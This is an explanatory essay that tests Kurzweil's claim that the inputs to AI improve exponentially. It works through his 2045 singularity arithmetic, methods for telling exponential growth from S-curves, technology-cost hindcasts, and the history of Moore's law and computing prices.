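# Whether the building blocks of artificial intelligence improve exponentially

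## The claim and its place in singularity predictions

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The best-known forecast of one comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and a researcher at Google, who dates it to about 2045. His forecast rests on the premise that the inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) improve exponentially, which can be checked against measurements. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in each equal period. Its doubling time is then constant, and its graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by ten (an order of magnitude). The questions are whether the inputs to AI grow this way and, if they do, whether a singularity follows.

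Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections determine the network's output, and a network whose strengths have been set is called a model. During training, a computer runs many examples through the network and adjusts the strengths so that the answers improve. Kurzweil's example in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) is a network that learns to identify photographs of corgis. The arithmetic runs on chips, pieces of silicon that carry billions of tiny switches called transistors. Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a decimal point, and they measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The building blocks of AI are chips, the memory and electricity they need, the algorithms (procedures) for designing and training a model, and the training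 data. Kurzweil also includes knowledge of the human brain.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his premise the law of accelerating returns. In the essay of that name, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology evolves through two feedback loops. First, engineers use the best products of one stage to make the next, as when they design new computers using existing ones, and this makes progress exponential. Second, people spend more on improving a technology as it succeeds, as they do when computing gets cheaper, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects a new method to take over each time.

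He puts this into a small model. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and t time. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = c₂V. So dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets total spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The percentage growth rate of W is then c₁c₂N, which itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

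The conclusion depends on the assumption that a unit of computing yields the same amount of useful new knowledge however much people already know. Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. But he does not measure the yield, and if discoveries get harder to make, the model overstates the growth.

His evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines and computers from the twentieth century, which showed how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. The chart starts long before Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 24 months. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as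 the fifth in a series of methods of computing.

Kurzweil also applies the law far more widely, to technology as a whole and even to biological evolution. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. This is much harder to test, because it requires choosing a unit of progress. One candidate is economic productivity, but its growth has slowed. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published on the book's twentieth anniversary, notes that American productivity grew by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. The narrower claim about the inputs to AI could still be true.

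### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

The date comes from a comparison between computers and brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by a research group that studies AI forecasts, traces the argument through the 2005 book. In outline it runs:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. By then the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new hardware performs at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
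3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶. A single year's production thus matches the whole of humanity, but Kurzweil does not yet call this a singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence is still too small.
4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ computations per second. A year's production comes to 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and here he places the singularity.

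The figure for the brain is an estimate. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, and then multiplied by ten billion people. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a year after the book, Kurzweil (2006) gave a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ for one brain and said he used the top of it to be cautious. An error in the estimate would have a limited effect, because if the true figure were a hundred times higher, computing power that doubles every year would make up the difference in under seven years.

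The growth rate matters much more. The computing that $1,000 buys has to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, a period of about 13 years. That billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings (2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion), or one every 5.2 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 13 years | Time for a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (transistors per chip, Moore's law) | about 90-fold | 60 years |
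| 16 months (Kurzweil's figure in 2024) | about 860-fold | 40 years |
| 12 months (Kurzweil's figure in 2005) | about 8,200-fold | 30 years |
| 5.2 months (what the forecast requires) | a billionfold | 13 years |

So a steady continuation of Moore's law is too slow, and so is the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2005. Starting from 10¹⁷ in 2032, yearly doubling reaches 10²⁶ in about 2062. In Kurzweil's own data, price-performance (computing speed per dollar, after inflation) rose about 2.8 billion-fold in the 47 years from 1969 to 2016.

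The forecast therefore depends on a rising growth rate, and even that may not be enough. The curve Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines in 2001 grows faster than an exponential, but it passes 10¹⁹ in 2032 and reaches 10²⁶ only around 2049. Over that period, its doubling time shrinks from about ten months to about eight. His 2005 book starts from a lower point and reaches 10²⁶ sooner, so it needs faster growth than his 2001 formula provides.

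AI Impacts finds other gaps, including that Kurzweil compares the hardware produced in a year, which is a flow, with the brains that exist, which are a stock. AI Impacts thinks this makes little difference in practice if hardware lasts only a few years. The difference is indeed small when production grows fivefold a year, as a 5.2-month doubling time implies, because all the hardware ever built then amounts to only a quarter more than the latest year's output.

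The threshold is a more serious problem, because nothing in the argument explains why the transformation should happen only once a year's hardware outdoes humanity a billion times over. AI Impacts suggests that the number might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. But that would make 2045 the latest date, given the hardware forecast, whereas Kurzweil presents it as the expected date. A threshold of a million times would bring the date forward by four years at the required rate, and by 13 years at a doubling time of 16 months.

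### The second exponential: software

Kurzweil accepts that fast hardware alone does not produce intelligence, and calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". His prediction therefore also depends on exponential progress in what he calls the software of intelligence, and in 2005 he based this on brain research. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, as was the size of the databases of scans and models, and that researchers were turning the data into working simulations of brain regions soon after they got it. He concluded that effective software models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s, and that by the end of that decade a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges who converse by text cannot tell the machine from a person.

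Kurzweil rejected the objection that the brain is too complicated to copy. He argued that the genome holds the brain's design and, as he estimated, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, so the design must be vastly simpler than the brain itself. He also described brain research as an existence proof that at least one route to the software was open, and allowed that the algorithms might come from elsewhere.

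This half of the argument is looser than the hardware half. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil describes software as developing "fast" without measuring its progress in years or against the hardware, so he doesn't show that the two would be ready at the same time. Doubling the resolution of brain scanners also doesn't double our understanding of the brain. And AI developed in a different way. The language models of the 2020s came from training neural networks on large amounts of data and drew only loosely on neuroscience. Algorithms and data are now the more natural places to look for a second exponential trend, if there is one.

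### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps the law and both dates, 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity, and includes a chart of price-performance from 1939 to 2023. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is consistent with the doubling time of about 16 months he gives. The yearly doubling in the earlier book would instead have given a factor of some 260,000 over those 18 years. *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that the computing available for $1,000 in 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's forecast. It also reports that Kurzweil's new book offers no numerical forecast of price-performance to replace the old one.

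Kurzweil's account of where the software comes from has also changed. He now credits cheap computing, which made neural networks with many layers practical from the mid-2010s, as well as better algorithms and large data sets. He still considers the brain important as something to connect to computers. He expects such links in the 2030s and, by 2045, an expansion of human minds by a factor of millions.

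Keeping the predicted dates even though hardware is behind schedule is odd but not contradictory. Software may have made up the difference, or the original hardware threshold may have been far too high. Either way, the old calculation no longer supports 2045, so that date needs a different argument.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

"AI is improving exponentially" can mean at least four things, and a chart that supports one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

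The most modest version of the claim is that each input to AI grows exponentially. Testing it requires a long data series for each input (chip prices, memory, energy, total computing, algorithms and data) to see whether the percentage growth holds steady. Evidence for one input doesn't show that the others grow exponentially. Kurzweil's best data concern the price of computation, but a model also needs electricity and training data.

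A bolder claim is that the growth rate itself rises. Plain exponential growth can be mistaken for this, because it also produces each equal amount of progress in less time than the last. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2000, in the next 14 years, and as much again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the sequence and calls the reasoning absurd. He would be right if every interval were half the one before, since 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on adds up to 28, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a pace that doubles every decade gives intervals of roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which keep getting shorter without ever adding up to a finite total. Kurzweil has always denied that his singularity involves an infinity. If the growth rate were rising, doubling times would shrink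 from one period to the next. For the price of computation, Kurzweil's figure lengthened from 12 months to 16 between his two books, which counts against him.

Another claim is that ability grows with the inputs. Benchmark scores and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish are evidence for or against it. History gives some reason for caution. Computing became cheaper by orders of magnitude over several decades, but programs built from hand-written rules still hit what Kurzweil calls a "complexity ceiling", where each new rule caused more mistakes than it fixed. More computing did not solve this problem, though it did make neural networks succeed, late and rather suddenly. The form of the relation also matters. If every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of ability, then exponential growth in computing produces only linear progress in what AI can do.

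Finally, the growth has to last long enough to matter. The evidence on this concerns limits set by the physics of chips, the supply of power, the money investors will provide, and the stock of human writing. Kurzweil says that a straight line on a logarithmic chart may be extended only if the methods to sustain it are available and will not run out. How much growth is enough depends on the predicted outcome. A system that can do the work of a human researcher might need only a few more doublings, in which case a limit ten years away would come too late to prevent it. The calculation in the 2005 book requires 30 doublings after the early 2030s.

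## How to tell exponential growth from growth that looks like it

To find out whether an input to AI grows exponentially, an analyst has to rule out other curves that look much the same for years. Fitting different curves to the same data produces very different forecasts. An exponential keeps rising at the same percentage rate, a logistic curve (or S-curve) levels off at a ceiling, and a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a particular date.

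### The curves

In the formulas below, y is the quantity, t is time, and d is the doubling time. For the logistic curve, d is the doubling time at the start.

| Growth | Formula | Percentage growth rate | Shape on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Falls steadily | Rises ever less steeply |
| Exponential | y = a · 2^(t/d) | Constant | Straight line |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − M)/d)) | Nearly constant at first, half as high at the midpoint M, then close to zero | Straight line that bends over and flattens at the ceiling K |
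| Hyperbolic | y = C / (T − t) | Rises without limit as the date T approaches | Steepens until it is vertical at T |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Logistic growth starts out like an exponential, but its percentage rate shrinks in proportion to the room left under a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity, which would become infinite at a finite date. If that date is 40 years away, the quantity takes 20 years to double, then ten, then five, and so on, and these times add up to 40 years. Bess reads Kurzweil as describing this kind of growth, but Kurzweil's own double exponential never reaches infinity.

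The computer scientist Ed Felten writes in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment, pointing out that the human population's annual growth rate rose from 0.001 percent to 0.01 percent, then to 0.1 percent and 1 percent. He also expects such acceleration to end at some point, but how far it can go before then is an open question.

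### How long a logistic curve passes for an exponential

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve, at first doubling every year and then levelling off at a ceiling K. At n years before the midpoint, the logistic curve is at K/(1 + 2ⁿ), and the exponential that matches its early growth is at K/2ⁿ. The logistic curve is therefore lower by a fraction 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is also the share of the ceiling already reached.

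| Years before the midpoint | Share of the ceiling reached, and gap below the exponential | Growth over the next year | Growth left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5% | 97% | 65-fold |
| 3 | 11% | 80% | 9-fold |
| 2 | 20% | 67% | 5-fold |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 3-fold |
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 2-fold |

If a typical measurement is off by 20 percent, an analyst can hardly tell exponential growth from growth that levels off at a ceiling until the quantity has reached a fifth of that ceiling. By then it can only grow another fivefold, a little over two doublings. Frequent measurements would help, because their errors partly cancel out. But the analyst also has to estimate the exponential curve from the same data, which hides some of the gap between the two curves.

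A trend with no visible slowdown shows only that the ceiling is probably several times higher than the present level. The curve would look the same whether the ceiling were ten times higher or a million times higher. Evidence about a distant ceiling has to come from other sources, such as the physics of chips or the supply of electricity.

### Testing one curve against another

Analysts often take the logarithm of each measurement, fit a straight line and report R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. A high R² is weak evidence of exponential growth. For example, suppose we have 11 yearly values from the logistic curve above, with no measurement error, ending at the midpoint. A straight line fitted to their logarithms has an R² of 0.996 and implies a doubling time of 13 months. But by the last year the growth rate has halved, and the quantity can never more than double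 from there.

The residuals, the distances of the points from the line, reveal the slowdown. If growth is exponential, they scatter at random. In this example the first three points lie below the line, the next six above it and the last two below it, so the residuals form an arch. Growth faster than exponential produces a bowl instead. Noise can easily hide either pattern. Here every point except the last lies within 15 percent of the line, so measurement errors of 20 percent would hide most of the arch.

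A better method is to fit rival curves and compare them. A curve with more adjustable numbers (parameters) can fit the data more closely just by matching random noise, so statisticians add a penalty for each parameter. One common score is the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses a penalty of 2k instead of k ln n, and a lower score is better on both.

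*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) applied these tests to six measures of computing hardware. The measures cover storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost, and five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The residuals from straight-line fits showed that the trends were curved. The researchers then fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case. In all six series, the best fit was a curve with shrinking doubling times, and they could reject the exponential.

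This supports Kurzweil's claim that growth in computing sped up over the long run, but it doesn't support any particular formula. The researchers compared a hyperbolic curve, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a break, and the BIC scores were too close to rank them clearly. The three curves nearly coincide over the historical period and then diverge widely. The dates at which the hyperbolic curves reach infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful. The researchers also warn that all these fits describe past data and may fail to predict new data.

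A hindcast deals with that last problem. The analyst picks a past date, fits the curve using only data from before it, and compares the forecast with what happened next. But someone who already knows the outcome can still choose a forecasting rule that would have worked. Publishing a forecast before the outcome is known rules this out, but then everyone has to wait for the result.

### Hindcasts of many technologies

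The largest hindcasts are of costs, and exponential extrapolation did fairly well in them. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. Each series gives inflation-adjusted unit cost and yearly output over 10 to 39 years. The researchers fitted six forecasting rules to the data up to a given year, forecast the later costs, and repeated this from many starting years.

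One of the rules was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. On average, the square root of the forecast error (measured as a base-10 logarithm) started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast. A typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after 20. For a technology that halves in cost every two years, the 20-year error amounts to about three years of progress. But a technology that gets 2 percent cheaper a year falls in cost by only a third in 20 years, so an error of that size would make the forecast useless. However, some products that improved slowly, such as beer and aluminium, had the smallest errors.

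The test also showed why hindcasts are worth doing. One rule, by the economist William Nordhaus, combined time and production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, improved the method by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus an average change and a random shock. The effects of shocks therefore persist and accumulate, whereas a forecast from an ordinary trend line returns to the line after an unusually expensive year. To make a forecast, they averaged the last five yearly changes and extended that average from the latest cost. They did this 6,391 times for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead.

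In the basic version of the model, the average squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes averaged to estimate the trend. The τ comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend, which grows as the trend is extended further. With m = 5, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. The real errors grew at much the same pace, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the model that allows for these runs matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although fewer series were long enough to test this.

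Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies with faster progress had larger year-to-year swings around their trend. Transistor costs fell by about 39 percent a year, with swings of roughly 24 percent. Solar panel costs fell by about 10 percent a year, with swings of 15 percent. Since computing hardware is among the fastest-improving technologies in the sample, forecasts of its progress should have wide error margins.

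They finished with a forecast that others can check. Using prices up to 2013, they expected solar panels to keep getting about 10 percent cheaper a year, with a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Such forecasts can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of forecasts with actual costs for six energy technologies. Every method, whether based on experts or past data, tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

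For their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and left out 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Their results therefore describe only technologies that improved. Neither team tested a logistic curve, so although the hindcasts show that an exponential is a useful rule of thumb for a decade or two, they don't show that it predicts better than an S-curve.

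### Does progress depend on time or on production?

Wright's law gave the best forecasts in the 2013 comparison, and it doesn't include time as a variable. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed, from data on aeroplanes, that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The formula is y = Bx^(−w), where y is cost and x is the total number of units ever made. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

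Nagy and colleagues found little difference between the forecasts of Wright's law and Moore's law. They explain this with an argument by Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change. If cost falls exponentially at a rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then cost follows Wright's law with w = m/g. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again gave Wright's law only a slight advantage. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

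Wright's law and Moore's law would give different predictions if production stopped growing exponentially. If an industry made the same number of units each year, its cumulative production would grow only linearly, and each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Costs would then fall more and more slowly under Wright's law, but would keep falling at the same exponential rate under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues say that their database doesn't contain enough cases of this kind to determine which law is more accurate.

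This matters for AI because spending on chips has grown so fast. If Wright's law is right, that spending has partly caused computing to get cheaper, and an investment slump would slow progress in price-performance as well as purchases. Some technologists think the trend depends less on spending. *transcending moores law* (2009), an investor's blog post, claims that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term trend in computing. That is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend strongly on the economy, although wartime governments also paid for several of the early computers.

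### Choices that decide the answer

An analyst makes several choices before running any test, and each can turn a curve into a straight line or the reverse.

The most basic difficulty is choosing what to measure. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) found no exponential trend over ten centuries in the projectile energy of small arms, from bows to modern firearms. It then used the data to derive a different measure of performance from several features of each weapon, and this measure grew faster than exponentially for some 800 years. The pattern may be real, but anyone who searches for a measure that grows regularly is likely to find one. Computing has a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* points out that the clock speed of processors stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip continued to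 do so. It also notes that Kurzweil talked past one of his critics, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, because Kurzweil used "exponential" loosely and Tuomi used it strictly.

Even a good unit can come to mean something different over time. Farmer and Lafond mention television sets, which became much better as well as cheaper, so the fall in price understates the progress. A kilowatt-hour of electricity has not changed, but producing it cleanly and safely costs more.

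The start date can matter just as much. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay, fits a faster-than-exponential curve to the long history of computing and gets a current doubling time of about 0.93 years. Studies of recent hardware find more than two years. The essay attributes the difference to the shorter studies' focus on a single type of chip. A simpler explanation is that the old curve no longer fits, since the recent studies measure the present growth rate directly and find a doubling time more than twice as long as the curve gives. But splitting a series into segments can also mislead. The investor Steve Jurvetson told Nagy and colleagues for their 2011 study that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

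The choice of which data series to show can also make growth look exponential. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls Kurzweil a master of producing exponential and faster-than-exponential plots but warns about data selection, a point he credits to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* makes a similar complaint about the 2005 book. When a reader asked in the comments for technologies that broke the pattern, others listed nuclear power, transport, drug discovery and construction costs. The speed record for manned aircraft, for instance, dated from 1976. Another commenter replied that many technologies do improve by a steady percentage, and the hindcasts support this, though most improve much more slowly than computers. Data selection is therefore a bigger problem for Kurzweil's claims about technology in general than for his claims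 about computing.

For AI, analysts must also decide which models belong to the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at a given time. A series that includes only record-holders can never fall, however disappointing the other models are. Defining the frontier by training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) leaves out models that achieve good results with less compute, which a definition based on test scores may include.

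*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) states that AI is "advancing exponentially" and presents doubling times for 12 measures. For example, the training compute of frontier models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and August 2024, and the number of industrial robots newly installed in China doubled every 37 months.

The researchers fitted only exponential curves, without trying linear, logistic or hyperbolic ones. They took logarithms, fitted a straight line and calculated the doubling time from its slope. They began with 298 variables and kept the 158 that were growing, had an R² of at least 0.5 and gave a reasonably precise doubling time. Then they selected 12 as representative. These filters are too loose to identify exponential growth. A quantity that rises in a straight line from 1 to 10 over ten yearly measurements would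 pass all of them, with an R² of 0.91. Four of the 12 published series contain only five to seven points.

They projected AI's abilities to 2030 from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, a series to which other analysts have fitted a logistic curve. They included only the ten models, out of 32, with "gpt" in their names. This choice barely changed the doubling time, which is about seven months for those ten models and 6.8 months for all 32.

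### Does a stack of S-curves make an exponential?

Kurzweil accepts that each method of computing follows an S-curve, but argues that the overall trend stays exponential because new methods keep replacing old ones. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article about genome data, similarly treats Moore's law as the sum of many S-curves, one for each innovation. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, also apply S-curves to the number of components on a chip.

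But stacking S-curves doesn't by itself produce an exponential. If a new method arrives every ten years with a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last, the total doubles about once a year on average. If each ceiling is only twice as high, the total doubles once a decade. If the ceilings rise by equal amounts, growth is linear, and if the next method comes late, the total plateaus. Kurzweil therefore needs to explain why new methods should keep arriving on time, with ceilings that rise by a steady factor. His main evidence is that this has happened through five methods of computing, which is encouraging but a small sample.

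Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, objects that the larger trend is an S-curve too. He thinks growth runs into limits at every scale, and a chain of small S-curves forms a big one. He fitted a logistic curve to 28 milestones in history and concluded that the pace of change was already near its peak. That conclusion depends heavily on which events count as milestones, as do Kurzweil's charts of history. The general objection is sound, since nothing physical grows forever, but it doesn't establish how high the limit is. Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from physical limits that reaching those limits would transform the world anyway.

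Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, tried to determine whether AI is growing exponentially. They fitted a "multi-logistic" model, the sum of several logistic curves, mainly to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They found three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and concluded that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. The model's AIC score was 168.6, far better than the 443.7 of a single exponential.

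The evidence is much weaker than this comparison suggests. Another formula, the log-periodic power law, scored 168.9, which is practically a tie. Researchers usually use it to describe financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date. So a curve that levels off and one associated with runaway growth fit the data about equally well. Jin and colleagues ran no hindcast, and their data stop before the estimated midpoint of the current wave. They did find a similar midpoint in the number of AI papers, but counts of systems and papers don't measure what the systems can do. New systems could become much more capable even as their number levels off.

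The fitted numbers even suit Kurzweil's argument. The three waves have ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The second ceiling is about four times the first and the third is about 26 times the second, with intervals of 36 and 31 years between the waves. A fourth wave that continued this pattern would make the overall growth faster than exponential. The model forecasts a decline because it leaves out a fourth wave, and it cannot predict whether one will come.

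### A checklist for one component

These checks apply to any single input, such as the price of computing or the amount of training data. No one check is decisive, and a short or noisy series may not show whether the trend is exponential.

| Check | Counts for exponential growth | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | It means the same thing throughout, and the analyst chose it before seeing the trend | Its meaning changes, or the analyst picked it because it gave a straight line |
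| Selection | The trend appears in all comparable series | Failed or stagnant series are missing |
| Frontier | Other reasonable definitions give a similar doubling time | The doubling time depends on which models the analyst includes |
| Doubling time | It is about the same in the early, middle and latest parts of the series | It lengthens (a possible S-curve) or shrinks (faster than exponential) |
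| Residuals | They scatter at random around the line | They form an arch or a bowl |
| Rival curves | The exponential clearly beats linear, logistic and hyperbolic curves after the penalty for parameters | A rival clearly wins; a near tie supports neither |
| Hindcasts and advance forecasts | Errors are small and fall on both sides | Growth repeatedly comes in below, or above, the forecast |
| Causes and limits | The known ceiling is many doublings away, and a successor method already works | The ceiling is a few doublings away, or growth relied on spending that cannot keep rising |

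## The price of computation

For Kurzweil's forecast to hold, $1,000 must buy 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s. For half a century, computing got cheaper mainly because engineers made transistors smaller.

### What Moore's law says

Manufacturers print transistors onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into chips. Processing a wafer costs roughly the same however many transistors it holds. If engineers halve the length and width of a transistor, four times as many fit on the wafer and each costs about a quarter as much.

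Tuomi explains in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Gordon Moore's 1965 article considered how the number of components on a chip affects the cost of each one. Packing more components onto a chip spreads its cost over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. So in any year there is a number of components per chip at which each one is cheapest. Moore put that number at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He observed that it had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and extrapolated to 65,000 components by 1975.

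In 1975 Moore broke the growth down into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger and their components 32 times denser, which together gave a 640-fold increase. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to cleverer circuit layouts. He thought engineers had little left to gain from better layouts, so he predicted that the number of components on the most complex chips would soon double only every two years. This prediction became known as Moore's law.

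Moore's law doesn't cover speed or price. Speed also depends on how fast the components switch and how the designer arranges them, and the price of a computer includes memory, disks and a screen. The popular version, in which computing power doubles every 18 months, came from a colleague of Moore's at Intel who combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. Moore denied having said this: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years."

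### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor's clock sets how fast it carries out its steps. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives a median clock speed of 8 million cycles per second for computers of the 1980s, 182 million for the 1990s and 1.8 billion for 2000 to 2006. Growth nearly stopped soon afterwards, and processors still run at a few billion cycles per second.

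In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why smaller transistors could also run faster. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly P = CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers halve every dimension and the voltage, capacitance halves, V² falls to a quarter, and the transistor can switch twice as fast, so its power falls to ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼. The transistor also takes up a quarter of the area. A chip of the same size therefore holds four times as many transistors, running twice as fast, and gives off no more heat per square millimetre. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

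Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because the transistors' operating voltage could not keep falling. A transistor that switches at a very low voltage never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it wastes power. With the voltage stuck near one volt, halving the transistors' dimensions and doubling the clock speed would quadruple the power per area. Even at an unchanged clock speed, it would double.

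Designers instead used the extra transistors to perform more operations at once. That does little to speed up a program in which each step depends on the one before. But training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that can run at the same time, so AI kept benefiting from smaller transistors after the speed of a single processor had levelled off.

### Prices since 1850

Comparing the price of computation from clerks with pencils to modern processors requires a common unit. The usual choice is the cost of some basic operation, because this works for every kind of machine, according to The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025). Kurzweil's chart also uses this measure.

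Nordhaus built a more elaborate index from 253 devices. His unit was the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured early machines by addition speed, those from the 1940s to the 1970s by formulas that also include memory and word length, and later ones by standard test programs. He then divided each machine's performance by the cost of owning and running it. To check this chain of measures, a colleague timed a modern computer on simple sums and found it 470 billion times faster than a person, compared with 410 billion on the index.

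By this measure the cost of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, but nearly all of the fall came after 1944. Before then, the estimated decline was 0.6 percent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After that the rate varied a great deal:

| Period | Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 18 months |
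| 1955–1965 | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 14 months |

Only the accelerations around 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown between them. Other long series give a similar average. AI Impacts compared three of them and found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years since the 1940s, or doubled every 18 to 20 months.

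The table partly supports Kurzweil, since the price of computing fell faster in the 1990s than in the 1950s. But he describes a growth rate that rises smoothly, and the rate in the table fell for 40 years before it jumped. The two series also differ on the early twentieth century. Kurzweil's doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950 implies 13 doublings, while Nordhaus's rates imply fewer than four. Nordhaus includes operating costs, which may account for some of the gap, and he warns that his figures for pre-1945 machines could contain large errors.

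### The dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil

In a 2002 paper, Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who had spent 14 years at Nokia, argued that none of the common versions of Moore's law had ever been valid and that computing had not grown exponentially.

He began with the number of transistors on Intel's processors, which had doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months within the Pentium families. Much of the later growth came from memory that Intel had moved onto the processor. He also showed how easily an analyst can straighten a curve by choosing the dates. A 16-kilobit memory chip, for example, can be dated to 1976, when it was first sold, or to 1983, when its sales peaked.

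He next looked at Intel's own speed ratings, in millions of instructions per second, which doubled only about every three years and did not change for three and a half years after 1982. He considered such ratings nearly meaningless anyway, because a computer's power depends on the task and the software.

Finally, Tuomi took economists' estimates of how fast the price of a computer of constant quality was falling and converted them into halving times. None of the halving times was close to 18 months.

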